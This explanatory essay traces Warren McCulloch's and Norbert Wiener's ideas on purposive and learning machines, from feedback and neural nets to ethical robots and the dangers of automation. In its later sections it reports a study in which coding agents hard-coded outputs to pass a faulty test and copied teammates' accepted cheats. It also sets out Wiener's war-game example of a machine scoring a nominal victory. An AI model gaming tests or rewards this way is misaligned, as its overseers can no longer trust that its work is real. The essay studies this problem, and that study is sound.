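# Warren McCulloch and Norbert Wiener on Machines with Purposes

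## What McCulloch and Wiener agreed on, 1943 to 1948

Warren McCulloch (1898–1969), an American neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician, helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Both held that a machine can have purposes and can learn, and both said so in the 1940s, when the first electronic computers had barely started to run. They agreed on a good deal, nearly all of it by 1948. Later readers tend to contrast them because McCulloch came to think that machines could learn ethics by dealing with one another, while Wiener warned that a machine may pursue a goal its makers never intended.

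McCulloch came to study the brain through philosophy. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, a memoir from the last year of his life, he remembered telling a teacher at Haverford College that he wanted to know just two things: what a number is, that people can know it, and what a person is, that they can know a number. He went on to study psychology, then went to medical school, and then worked on the neurological wards of Bellevue Hospital in New York. In 1941 he moved to the University of Illinois in Chicago to build a research group on the biology behind psychiatry.

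Wiener had also trained as a philosopher, and had studied under Bertrand Russell. According to McCulloch, short sight and clumsy hands kept Wiener out of experimental biology, though he never lost interest in it. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from about 1920. At a monthly dinner at Harvard Medical School he met Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, and the two agreed that the most fruitful areas of science lay between established fields. In 1947 they named the area they were working in "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman.

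### Purpose as negative feedback

The work on purpose grew out of research on anti-aircraft fire. Planes had become so fast relative to the shells that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be. Early in the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to design a device that would predict a plane's path. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building a special predictor for curved flight. But Wiener and Bigelow had also needed to describe how a person follows a target, because a human gunner was usually part of the system. They settled on what control engineers call feedback, in which the difference between the intended and actual motion becomes a new input.

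If that was right, too much feedback should disrupt human movement as it does a ship's steering engine, which can swing the rudder too far one way, then too far the other, until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this, and he said at once that some did. Patients with purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, overshoot when they reach for a pencil and go into an uncontrollable oscillation. One matching symptom is weak evidence for a theory of voluntary action, but it convinced the three men that they had enough for a paper.

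*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sorted behaviour by what an outside observer can see, leaving aside what the behaving thing is made of. It called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because although its designer had a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, there is no final state toward which it moves. A gun does not meet it either, since one can fire it at random.

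The torpedo has negative feedback, meaning that it uses information about the result of its action to reduce its distance from the goal. A purposive machine, in this sense, is one that acts to reach a goal and corrects its errors through negative feedback. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the input and corrects nothing. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but they also described a snake striking at a frog as purposeful behaviour without it. The strike is over before any information about the frog could change it. They also admitted that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague".

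Under the 1943 definition, a torpedo turns because of its present error, so it can have a goal and still be as deterministic as any other device. This removed one old reason for scientists to distrust talk of purpose, which had seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, as if the future target pulled the torpedo along.

Both men illustrated the idea with the governor of a steam engine. McCulloch described how it works in *Machines That Think and Want*. The engine turns an upright shaft from which two balls hang. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and pull a lever that partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

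Here is the governor with invented numbers. Someone has set it to 100 revolutions a minute. The engine takes on a heavier load and drops to 90, so the error, the goal minus the actual speed, is 10. Suppose each correction changes the speed by half the error. The valve opens enough to add 5, which brings the engine to 95. The next correction adds 2.5, the one after that 1.25, and the speed creeps up toward 100. (A real governor corrects continuously, and not in steps.) More generally, if each correction equals *k* times the error, then

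new error = (1 − *k*) × old error,

and the error dies away only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. With *k* at 1.5 the engine overshoots to 105, falls back to 97.5 and settles. With *k* at 2.5 it goes from 90 to 115, then to 77.5, then to 133.75, each swing wider than the last. That is the steam engine's version of purpose tremor.

In the governor McCulloch described, moving the lever's pivot changes *k*, which engineers call the gain, and changing the length of an adjustable link changes the goal. If someone resets the link to 120 while the engine is running steadily at 100, the error immediately becomes 20, although the engine itself has not changed. With *k* back at one half, the same balls and valve then take the speed to 110, 115, 117.5 and on toward 120. McCulloch noted that moving the link takes hardly any work compared with the engine's, but that its information is "all important". The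 mechanism will hold any speed within its range, and no part of it distinguishes a sensible setting from a ruinous one.

McCulloch accepted the whole account. Purposive acts stop when they reach their ends, he wrote, and only negative feedback behaves like that.

### Neurons as relays

McCulloch's own 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, dealt with thought. He wrote it with Walter Pitts, a logician who was still in his teens when they met in Chicago. The paper started from a drastically simplified neuron that either fires or does not. It fires when enough excitatory signals reach it at nearly the same moment, but a single inhibitory signal is enough to stop it. Signals take one fixed delay to pass from neuron to neuron, and the wiring never changes. McCulloch later compared such a neuron to a telegraph relay, a switch that sends out a signal when an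 incoming one trips it.

Take two of these relays, A and B, both connected to a third, C.

- If one signal is enough to trip C, then C fires when A *or* B has just fired.
- If C needs two signals at once, it fires only when A *and* B have just fired.
- If A excites C and B inhibits it, C fires when A has fired *and not* B.

Plain "not B" is harder, because C would have to fire when nothing had reached it. McCulloch and Pitts proved more generally that a net without loops can compute a logical expression only if that expression is false when all its inputs are false. A relay that fires at every step, for instance by triggering itself again through a loop, solves the problem. If this relay replaces A in the third circuit, C fires exactly when B has not fired.

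"And", "or" and "not" are enough to build every function of ordinary propositional logic, and McCulloch and Pitts showed how to wire a net to a given specification. Their example was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only a moment, but cold if it stays there. They specified a "cold" neuron that fires if the cold receptor fired both one and two steps ago, and a "heat" neuron that fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and then stopped. A brief touch makes the cold receptor fire once. The "cold" neuron stays silent because it needs two firings in a row, and the "heat" neuron fires three steps after the touch.

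McCulloch came to treat the brain as a computing machine because he saw each neuron's firing as a proposition, true or false, that certain other neurons had fired. A net of neurons could then work out the consequences of what the senses deliver, and a net with loops could also retain signals from the past. In 1948, in the discussion of a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, McCulloch said that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine" (quoted in Husbands and Holland, 2012, *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*). A Turing machine is the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape.

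McCulloch and Pitts's paper proved less than many readers supposed. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and colleague of McCulloch's, pointed out in *Introduction to Embodiments of Mind by Warren S. McCulloch* (1965) that a finite net cannot compute everything a Turing machine can, and that the paper does not show the brain to be a machine. The paper does define "computing machine" exactly enough to make the comparison worth drawing. Real learning changes the connections between neurons. McCulloch and Pitts could imitate it with fixed wiring and loops, but they said outright that they did not regard this formal equivalence as an explanation of what happens in the tissue. McCulloch later wrote that they had made their neurons "deliberately as impoverished as possible".

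Wiener took to the idea quickly. When Pitts came to MIT in the autumn of 1943 to work with him, Wiener showed him modern vacuum tubes and explained that they were the ideal means of building Pitts's neural circuits in metal. Wiener thought that the all-or-none firing of a neuron was "precisely analogous" to choosing a binary digit, and that the fast computer offered an almost ideal model of the problems of the nervous system. Historians often date the birth of cybernetics to the two papers of 1943, as Asaro observes in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, and McCulloch gave the same year.

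### Aiken's stone

Many people who knew computers well thought all this was nonsense, including Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's Computation Laboratory and had conceived its Mark I calculator. "They can't think any more than a stone," he says in The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), where he calls the machines timesaving tools and rejects cybernetics entirely. In the same article, Wiener points out that the machines remember, choose and correct their own mistakes. He says a calculating machine is a mechanized thought process in the same way that a derrick is a mechanized muscle. McCulloch had gone further at a London symposium in 1949, where Husbands and Holland record him saying he had already shown that machines "can and do have ideas and purposes".

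Aiken had a reason besides professional irritation. Before a computer of 1950 could do anything, a mathematician had to break the problem into additions and subtractions and remove the errors, and a machine given nonsensical orders would produce nonsense. This is a fair description of the Mark II, but it applies less to a governor or a homing torpedo, which needs no new orders at each turn. The quarrel over whether machines think was also partly about what the word "thinking" means. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories told the Post that the machines would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Aiken narrowed the meaning. McCulloch and Wiener had defined their terms by what a system does, so a machine that did the right things met those definitions. The definitions did not address whether wanting something takes more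 than correcting an error.

### The Macy conferences

The two men did much of their arguing in person. McCulloch heard Rosenblueth present the ideas about purpose at a New York meeting of the Josiah Macy Foundation in 1942, and he was one of the physiologists at a gathering that Wiener and von Neumann called at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44. By McCulloch's account, someone at Princeton asked how to find out what a captured enemy device does without opening it, and Wiener advised feeding it random noise.

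From 1946 the foundation held ten conferences on feedback and circular causes, which McCulloch chaired. He and Frank Fremont-Smith of the foundation kept the group to about 25 and tried to include at least two people from each discipline, so that every speaker would have a listener who knew the jargon. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson came, along with psychologists, engineers and mathematicians. McCulloch remembered the first five meetings as "intolerable". Some participants left in tears, and Wiener demanded to be allowed to finish his sentence. Wiener described the first meeting as mostly instructive papers, although McCulloch said there had been none.

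At one of these meetings McCulloch skimmed the galley proofs of *Cybernetics* for an hour. He later wrote that he understood its philosophy and "largely concurred" with it. The book already contained a passage, written in 1947, in which Wiener called the moral position of the field's founders "to say the least, not very comfortable", because they could only hand their work to the world of Belsen and Hiroshima. In his memoir, McCulloch does not dispute this passage.

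After the book came out, Wiener rarely found time for the conferences, though he helped arrange McCulloch's move to MIT. Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch and his group in the early 1950s, after the two men posed together at a 1951 congress in Paris.

No published exchange between them on the dangers of machines has come to light. The closest is a remark in McCulloch's memoir, written after Wiener's death, that philosophical problems, "often with an ethical or moral slant", had taken up most of Wiener's last four years. McCulloch regretted the result, complaining that physicians and "would-be social reformers" had started to misuse the word "cybernetics". He offered no reply on whether a machine might do harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Later readers have drawn the contrast between the two men on that question from their separate writings.

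## McCulloch's case that machines can learn ethics, 1945 to 1956

McCulloch wanted to know how an animal's nervous system chooses among its many conflicting goals. A governor doesn't have to choose, because it pursues only one goal, which somebody else sets. In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), he argued that three goals and six neurons are enough to make a single scale of value impossible. Most theories of value had assumed such a scale, on which the larger good wins.

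### Preferences that run in a circle

McCulloch started from choice, because an observer can see it. A choice arises when an animal could do either of two things but not both. In his scheme a closed circuit drives each act, and the circuit for the act that happens inhibits the circuit for the other. With three acts, A, B and C, suppose A's circuit inhibits B's and B's inhibits C's. If A's also inhibits C's, the acts form a hierarchy with A at the top. If C's inhibits A's instead, they form a ring, which McCulloch called a heterarchy, in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A. He pointed out that one can draw a hierarchy of any size on flat paper without crossing lines, while the ring needs one crossing or a surface shaped like a doughnut.

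He had met such a ring in his own research on taste. People comparing three rectangles, which he had divided into two, three and five equal parts, preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. In "Machines That Think and Want" (1950), McCulloch admitted that he had thrown these data away as inconsistent. A later essay added some rats. After a set period without food or sex, he reported, a hundred males will all prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. No numerical scale *v* can fit those choices, since it would need

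*v*(food) > *v*(sex) > *v*(avoiding shock) > *v*(food),

and no number is greater than itself.

McCulloch concluded that the idea of a common measure for all values was "a vain superstition" inherited from Plato. Someone who believes in a highest good can settle any conflict by choosing the greater good over the lesser. But if goods form a ring, each is lesser than some other, so this method never ends.

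It is less certain how often real animals choose like this. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined more than 20 studies of supposedly circular choice in people and animals, and found that the data generally fit non-circular preferences. They give the example of an adviser who meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has been teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the places A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. Over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. These totals look circular even though her ranking on any given day is not.

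Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If every choice comes from some ordinary ranking, and the mix of rankings is the same for each pair, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser barely passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If all hundred of McCulloch's rats chose as he said, they score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and no mixture of changing moods could explain their choices. But he named no experiment for the rats and gave no percentages for the rectangles.

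McCulloch also described a circle of preferences like the adviser's. Three people stand for office, and each prefers himself to the neighbour on his right, and that neighbour to the one on his left. In two-way votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. Circular choices alone therefore do not prove that a nervous system contains the ring McCulloch drew, although it could.

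In *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, Arbib says that the dictionary defines "heterarchy" as rule by an alien, and that cyberneticians came to use the word for any structure one might expect to be a hierarchy but that should not be one.

### Goals that someone else chooses

"Machines That Think and Want" also describes the governor and then the stretch reflex, in which the brain selects the length a muscle is to reach and the reflex brings the muscle to that length. McCulloch was cheerful about this kind of control, writing that government by "well-chosen values of ends sought by the governed" works "wonderfully well".

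The brain chooses for a muscle, but McCulloch did not explain who would choose well for a machine with many goals. His theory of value made the question harder to answer, because whoever sets the goals may have no scale for comparing them. In the same paper he wrote that "the machine inevitably goes to hell," noting that when two necessary acts are incompatible, we cannot be forgiven for omitting one on the ground that we had to do the other.

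Two years later he described a machine that gets its rules of conduct from the company it keeps.

### Learning the rules by playing

McCulloch read *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* to a conference on science, philosophy and religion in New York in September 1952, and the journal *Acta Biotheoretica* published it in 1956. McCulloch (1956) used "ethics" to mean the mode of behaviour that develops when creatures deal with one another and that serves the ends their association creates. He wrote at the start that "science has nothing to say" on questions of good and evil, and that scientists can only observe what organisms or machines choose and look for the causes. He also limited his society to two members because, in a group of three, any two can combine against the third, and he warned readers not to take the essay for an analysis of larger groups.

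The essay's machine plays games such as chess. It needs a feedback circuit with playing as its goal so that it will play whenever it finds an opponent, and once in a game it must also try to win. McCulloch wrote that the machine desires to play "and secondarily to win".

Suppose at first that someone has given the machine the rules and it only has to learn to play well. It begins with nearly random moves. Failure disrupts its internal state, while success leaves it unchanged, an idea McCulloch took from the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. The machine also stores which actions led to which results, so it repeats few of its errors. McCulloch thought a Turing machine could learn this way because an outside agent can also print symbols on its tape, and the machine's next operation depends on what it reads there.

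The hard part was memory. McCulloch cited an estimate from the time that such a player would have to store about 10<sup>13</sup> bits (1.25 terabytes, roughly what an ordinary disk holds today). Several people were trying to invent a suitable memory. He thought the rest of the circuitry would not have to be more complicated than that of some computers already running.

A machine that is not given the rules can still learn them if its opponent refuses to play unless it follows them. An illegal move then ends the game and defeats the machine's main desire, which is to play. The machine can work out the rules by induction, with the same circuits and memory that it used to improve its play. In a preface to the published essay, McCulloch decided that he had "supposed too much". If opponents also quit on a beginner who makes too many losing moves, the beginner will learn what winning is, and the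 desire to play is enough. The opponent's quitting then teaches both the rules and what winning is. A machine could perhaps separate the two lessons because an illegal move stops the game at once and weak play stops it only after a while, but McCulloch did not go into this. His last sentence still gives a human being two built-in feedbacks, "a desire to play and a desire to win".

McCulloch pictured a future with half a dozen or a hundred of these game-playing machines, each with a transmitter and receiver. A machine looking for a game would send out a call, find a free opponent and start playing. Each would enjoy something that neither could have alone, and to that extent their conduct would be social.

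### Ethical, moral and virtuous machines

McCulloch called a machine that learns the rules of a game from its opponents an ethical machine. He wrote that it is free in the sense that its makers have neither told it what it ought to do nor made it unable to misbehave. A moral machine has the rules programmed in beforehand, like a person with a revealed religion. A virtuous machine, which he compared to the Noble Savage, has its parts connected so that it can play only by the rules. All three machines may play equally well.

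The ethical machine can also learn Go, checkers or any other game its society plays, but it never learns any rule with certainty. McCulloch's example was castling, in which a player moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the king's other side in one turn. He described it in a single sentence, but one can fill in the steps.

1. The machine moves two pawns at once, and its opponent quits. It tries a knight and a bishop together, with the same result. Its opponents, meanwhile, have moved one piece at a time.
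2. The machine adopts the rule "never move two pieces in one turn", and its games now run without interruption.
3. An opponent castles. A thousand single moves could not prove the rule, but this one contradicts it. Either the rule has an exception or the opponent is cheating.
4. In the next game the machine castles, and the opponent plays on. The machine adds an exception for the king and rook.
5. Later it castles after its king has already moved, and the opponent quits. The exception has a condition, and there are others still to find.

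Rare rules take longer to learn. If some legal move turns up in one game out of 50, a machine that has played 50 games has about a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of never having encountered it. The machine has to act on a rule that is only probable. McCulloch conceded that this puts it at a disadvantage to the moral and virtuous machines.

McCulloch thought people were only partly ethical machines. As mammals, they need some behaviour that is right from birth, so they are partly virtuous. They are moral where their families and teachers have managed to program them, and they have to become ethical only so far as their society requires continual adjustment.

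### What the opponents have to supply

McCulloch's ethical machine is less free than he made it sound. The builder does not tell it the rules but does give it the desire to play, and quitting can punish only a machine that wants to continue. Some simple algebra, which McCulloch did not use, shows how much depends on this. Let *g* be what a machine gains by breaking a rule, *V* the value to it of the later games it would lose if its opponent quit, and *p* the chance that the opponent notices and does quit. Breaking the rule pays whenever

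*g* > *pV*.

If the later games are worth 10 and the gain is 2, the machine does better to cheat once *p* falls below one in five. If the machine has no desire to play, *V* is zero and any gain makes cheating the better choice. The same is true if the opponent cannot leave, because *p* is then zero. An employee with no other job or an animal in a cage may have good reason to object to how the game is going but be unable to end it.

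People outside the game have no sanction either. Two firms that fix prices by learning what each will tolerate would meet McCulloch's definition of ethics, because their behaviour serves the ends of their association, even though they overcharge their customers. McCulloch partly saw this. He wrote that a machine must treat others as having desires even if it only wants to use them, and that this "falls short of the Categorical Imperative", Kant's demand that we never treat people merely as means. He thought it might still be enough for "an ethic of enlightened selfishness".

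His technical claim, that a machine can work out rules it has never been told, has held up better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games in which the player gets no instructions and must discover the controls and what counts as winning. *Twin* (2026) reports that a leading model scored 7.8% when it played the games directly, 61.1% when it could work through a coding tool, and 93.3% when it also wrote and checked its own model of each game. The score compares how many actions a machine takes with how many a person takes on a first attempt.

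In these games a machine learns what is possible, but McCulloch's machine has to learn what others will allow. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this second skill. It places a newcomer in a simulated café or shop with other agents who share a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as an odd shape for the queue. The newcomer can break the rule, as an ethical machine can, but it then loses points and is marked with a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the researchers tested what it had learned in new situations. The best language model finished its task without a violation 55.3% of the time.

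Models sometimes changed their behaviour after incurring a penalty themselves, but they learned little from watching others act and incur penalties, and training them to do so helped little. McCulloch's machine must learn castling by watching others play, because no opponent will quit over its failure to castle.

### When the other player cheats

McCulloch himself raised the worst difficulty. If the opponent cheats "in any consistent way", the ethical machine will count the cheating among the rules, because it learns the rules only from its opponent. He joked that politicians know this phenomenon, and said it was probably one of the drawbacks of realism.

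In a related study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, most of them on a single OpenAI model. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Each agent had to write a program, and one of the tests for it was wrong. For example, a test of an addition program might expect 2 + 3 to give 6, so correct code would fail. An agent could cheat by making the program return 6 for those two inputs, which its instructions forbade, or it could report the faulty test. In many of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work, where an automatic label showed whether the system had accepted each program.

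| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (it rejected 171 of 172) | 34% |

The 33% came from one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When teams with an empty record did not get it, 4 of 68 cheated. Agents that copied an accepted cheat often gave its acceptance as their reason. So far this is close to what McCulloch expected, because the agents' conduct followed what the system let pass.

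The comparison fails in several places, though. McCulloch's machine takes cheating for a rule because nobody has told it the actual rule, whereas Vaid told every agent the rule. In McCulloch's terms, Vaid's agents were moral machines that broke a rule they had. McCulloch thought certainty about the rules gave moral machines an advantage, but it gave most of the models Vaid tested little protection once they could see a cheat that had been accepted. In Vaid's experiments, the bad example also came from a teammate rather than an opponent, no player could quit, and in most of the experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat.

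Rejection also had less effect than McCulloch's theory of learning would predict. Failure is supposed to disrupt the behaviour that led to it, but a third of the agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had nearly always been rejected. Vaid suggests that one reason is that every correct program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat showed the others a method that worked, whatever its label. These agents had also only watched another agent fail, and had not failed themselves.

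Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. If so, the model was protected by something its makers had instilled before it met any teammates, which McCulloch would have called moral or virtuous.

McCulloch left out larger groups, in which cheating can spread. Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of agents without one. In a group, an honest agent can also warn the rest, a remedy that two players do not have. In a separate experiment with small teams, after a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had already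 accepted it. McCulloch gave his machines transmitters and receivers so that they could find opponents and play at a distance, but he did not consider what would happen if one of them used its transmitter to report a cheat.

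## Wiener's warnings about the purposes given to machines, 1950 to 1960

Wiener worried about the goals that people give machines, whereas McCulloch's game-playing machines learned their rules from their opponents. He explained why to a general audience in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), which he revised in 1954. The first edition described the book as a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings", meaning organisations where all the orders come from above and nothing goes back up. Steve Heims, who quotes that line in his introduction to a 1989 reprint, found the 1954 edition more philosophical and less political. He regretted the loss of the original's bluntness, though several chapters hardly changed.

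### The automatic factory

In the 1954 edition, Wiener described a car factory with hardly any workers on the assembly line. A computer would run the line, with thermometers and photoelectric cells as its sense organs and motors, valves and clutches as its hands. The sensors would also report the result of each operation, so the whole factory would work by feedback. He thought a suitable computer might cost a few thousand dollars once manufacturers made it in moderate numbers. He expected the new tools to come into wide use in ten to twenty years, or in less than five if there was another great war.

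Wiener expected automatic machinery to bring benefits. The steam engine had replaced animals and slaves in pumping mines, and he thought automatic machinery could likewise end repetitive factory work and leave people time to develop themselves. He also feared that the results might be as trivial as most of what radio and the movies had produced. Machines could also run plants too dangerous for people and help the disabled. Wiener and his colleagues at MIT were building a device that turned speech into vibrations on the skin so that deaf people could follow it by touch. A test with a vocabulary of twelve words and 80 random repetitions produced only six errors.

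Wiener wrote that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its terms. If a machine does a job for a hypothetical dollar an hour, no employer needs to pay a person more than that. Wiener expected this to affect clerks as well as factory hands, though he thought the corner grocery and the corner garage were safe. He warned that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

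He had been giving this warning for some time. In 1948 he wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the new one was bound to devalue the brain, a passage Bynum quotes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. In a 1949 essay that John Markoff later described in the New York Times, he predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories kept valuing people as they did. In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he told the head of the car workers' union that he had repeatedly tried to warn the unions. In 1954 he added a more hopeful passage, saying that he had since attended two big meetings with business managers, had found many of them aware of the danger, and no longer felt as "thoroughly pessimistic" as in 1950.

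The automatic factory arrived more slowly than Wiener expected. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who disputed Wiener's warnings in print, observed in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) that it was "still not fully realized". Wiener's argument about wages does not depend on when the factory arrives, but it assumes that people who lose their work to a machine cannot find other work that they can do more cheaply than any machine. Wiener gave little reason to think so.

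### Literal machines and learning machines

Wiener thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" and very little "know-what", his term for knowing what one's purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano out of fascination with the mechanism rather than any particular interest in the music.

In the 1954 text, Wiener wrote that people who lack know-what will accept a machine's decisions without asking what principles lie behind them. He compared the results to two stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a magic charm to wish for a sum of money (£100 in Wiener's 1954 account, £200 in his 1960 one). A man from his son's employer then brings exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. The second wish brings the son back as a ghost, and the father needs the third to send it away. In the other story, from the *Arabian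 Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and releases a djinnee, a spirit that has sworn to kill him.

A decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw, because it is "completely literal-minded". Wiener advised examining the laws of its action beforehand to make sure they are acceptable. A machine that can learn is like the djinnee. It need not decide as its owners would have, or even in a way they could accept. Examining it beforehand gives less protection, since what it learns may change how it decides.

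Wiener suggested a partial safeguard. A builder can give a learning machine a *preference*, which makes some behaviour likely, or a *constraint*, which fixes the behaviour permanently. If the rules of chess are constraints, the machine can still learn tactics, but if they are only preferences, it may change "without notice" into one that does a totally different task. McCulloch's ethical machine has no such constraints. Wiener also thought that badly chosen opponents could ruin a good chess machine, as bad riders ruin a horse. McCulloch had a similar worry about opponents who cheat.

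In 1954, though, Wiener did not expect machines to take power for themselves. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in Le Monde, had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect statistics about people and calculate the best policy. Wiener answered that such a machine would be helpless by itself and far too crude to control humanity. He thought the danger was that a few people might use it to control the rest, or that leaders might govern as mechanically as if they had such a machine. He counted government bureaus, armies and corporations among the machines that give bad answers to bad questions.

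### A checkers program that learned

In the 1954 edition, Wiener wrote that it was still too early for a chess machine that learned. On 27 December 1959, he told a scientific meeting in Chicago about checkers programs that could already beat the people who wrote them. The lecture became *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in Science.

The best-known of these programs was Samuel's. He had worked on it since 1949, according to *Arthur Samuel*, an article in AI Magazine, and had the advantage that checkers players own many books of games in which experts have marked the good moves. No machine could follow every line of play to the end. A program therefore needs a figure of merit, the number by which a game-playing machine ranks its possible moves. Wiener's account suggests a simple version with three ingredients:

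merit = *a* × pieces + *b* × command + *c* × mobility.

"Pieces" counts the material won or lost, "command" measures control of the board, and "mobility" measures freedom to move. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each matters. In the simplest kind of machine the weights never change, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it again.

A learning machine also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing and works out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. Then it goes back to playing with the new weights. Suppose, for example, that the weights for pieces, command and mobility shift from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, and that the machine has to choose between two moves with these invented scores:

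| | Pieces | Command | Mobility | Merit at 9:4:4 | Merit at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Move B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 7 |

At first the machine passes up a chance to take a piece in order to get a freer position. After the change, it takes the piece. Nobody told it to prefer that move, and its goal is still to win.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, a checkers program that learned from its past games could show "a marked superiority" over its programmer. It remained clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because it used the same strategy throughout the game, and getting into position matters more than attacking when few pieces are left. Wiener later noted that Samuel, the programmer, had regained the lead. People can also learn from a record of past games, and in checkers they have time to do it.

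### The argument of 1960

Wiener argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like.

1. A machine can do a task better than the person who designed it, even if it is not more intelligent overall.
2. When a machine learns, its designer loses an effective understanding of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions.
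3. The machine may finish acting before anyone has understood what it is doing, so criticism comes too late to change the result.
4. If people cannot interfere in time, they must be quite sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Samuel's checkers program supports the first two steps, because it outplayed him for a while using weights he had not chosen. It gives little support to the third, because a checkers player can study the board before replying and can stop at any time. Wiener supported that step by arguing that people may eventually understand any machine they can build, but that this doesn't help if they need longer than the machine takes to act. He gave the example of a driver who reacts too slowly and may hit a wall before responding.

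The fourth step matters most where nobody can learn from mistakes. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch the weapons in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real wars, because fighting enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The machines would have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who wins.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game awards ten points for each enemy base destroyed and deducts one for each city lost at home. A plan that destroys six bases and loses 30 cities scores 30, while a plan that destroys two bases and loses no cities scores 20, so the machine learns to prefer the first. Wiener warned that a machine trained in this way might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. This kind of failure is now called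 reward hacking. Deducting a hundred points for each city would fix this example, but the designers would also have to think of everything else that matters and weight it correctly before the first real war, with no trial run to show them what they left out.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and who also obeys completely, but Wiener thought that nobody could have both. In his view, clever Greek slaves must often have controlled what their duller Roman masters did. As machines became more capable, he wrote, their dominance would likewise come "nearer and nearer".

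The comparison with a slave is a weaker argument than the war game, because a machine need not have wishes of its own, as a Greek philosopher did before he was enslaved. Part of the argument holds even if the machine has no wishes. A master who cannot judge his slave's advice has to follow it or ignore it, and if he always follows it, he is no longer making the decisions, even if the slave is perfectly loyal.

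### Knowing when to switch off

Wiener argued that being able to turn a machine off, the usual answer to these warnings, is not enough, because human action also depends on feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, a person with a working switch needs information about the machine to know when to use it.

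Wiener's example was a bottle factory with a program to produce as much as possible. The owner might go bankrupt, he wrote, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, so these are invented. The factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells them all. Then its main customer changes to cans, and sales fall to 4,000. The unsold stock is

(daily output − daily sales) × days before anyone notices,

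which after 180 days comes to 6,000 × 180, or 1,080,000 bottles. At five cents each they cost $54,000 to make. Even if the owner shuts the factory that afternoon, he will need another 270 days to sell them.

The switch worked, and the owner could have used it on any of those days. If he had checked the warehouse every week, he would have found at most 42,000 surplus bottles. But a factory ten times as fast, facing the same fall in sales, would pile up a million surplus bottles in about eleven days. A faster factory may therefore need more frequent checks.

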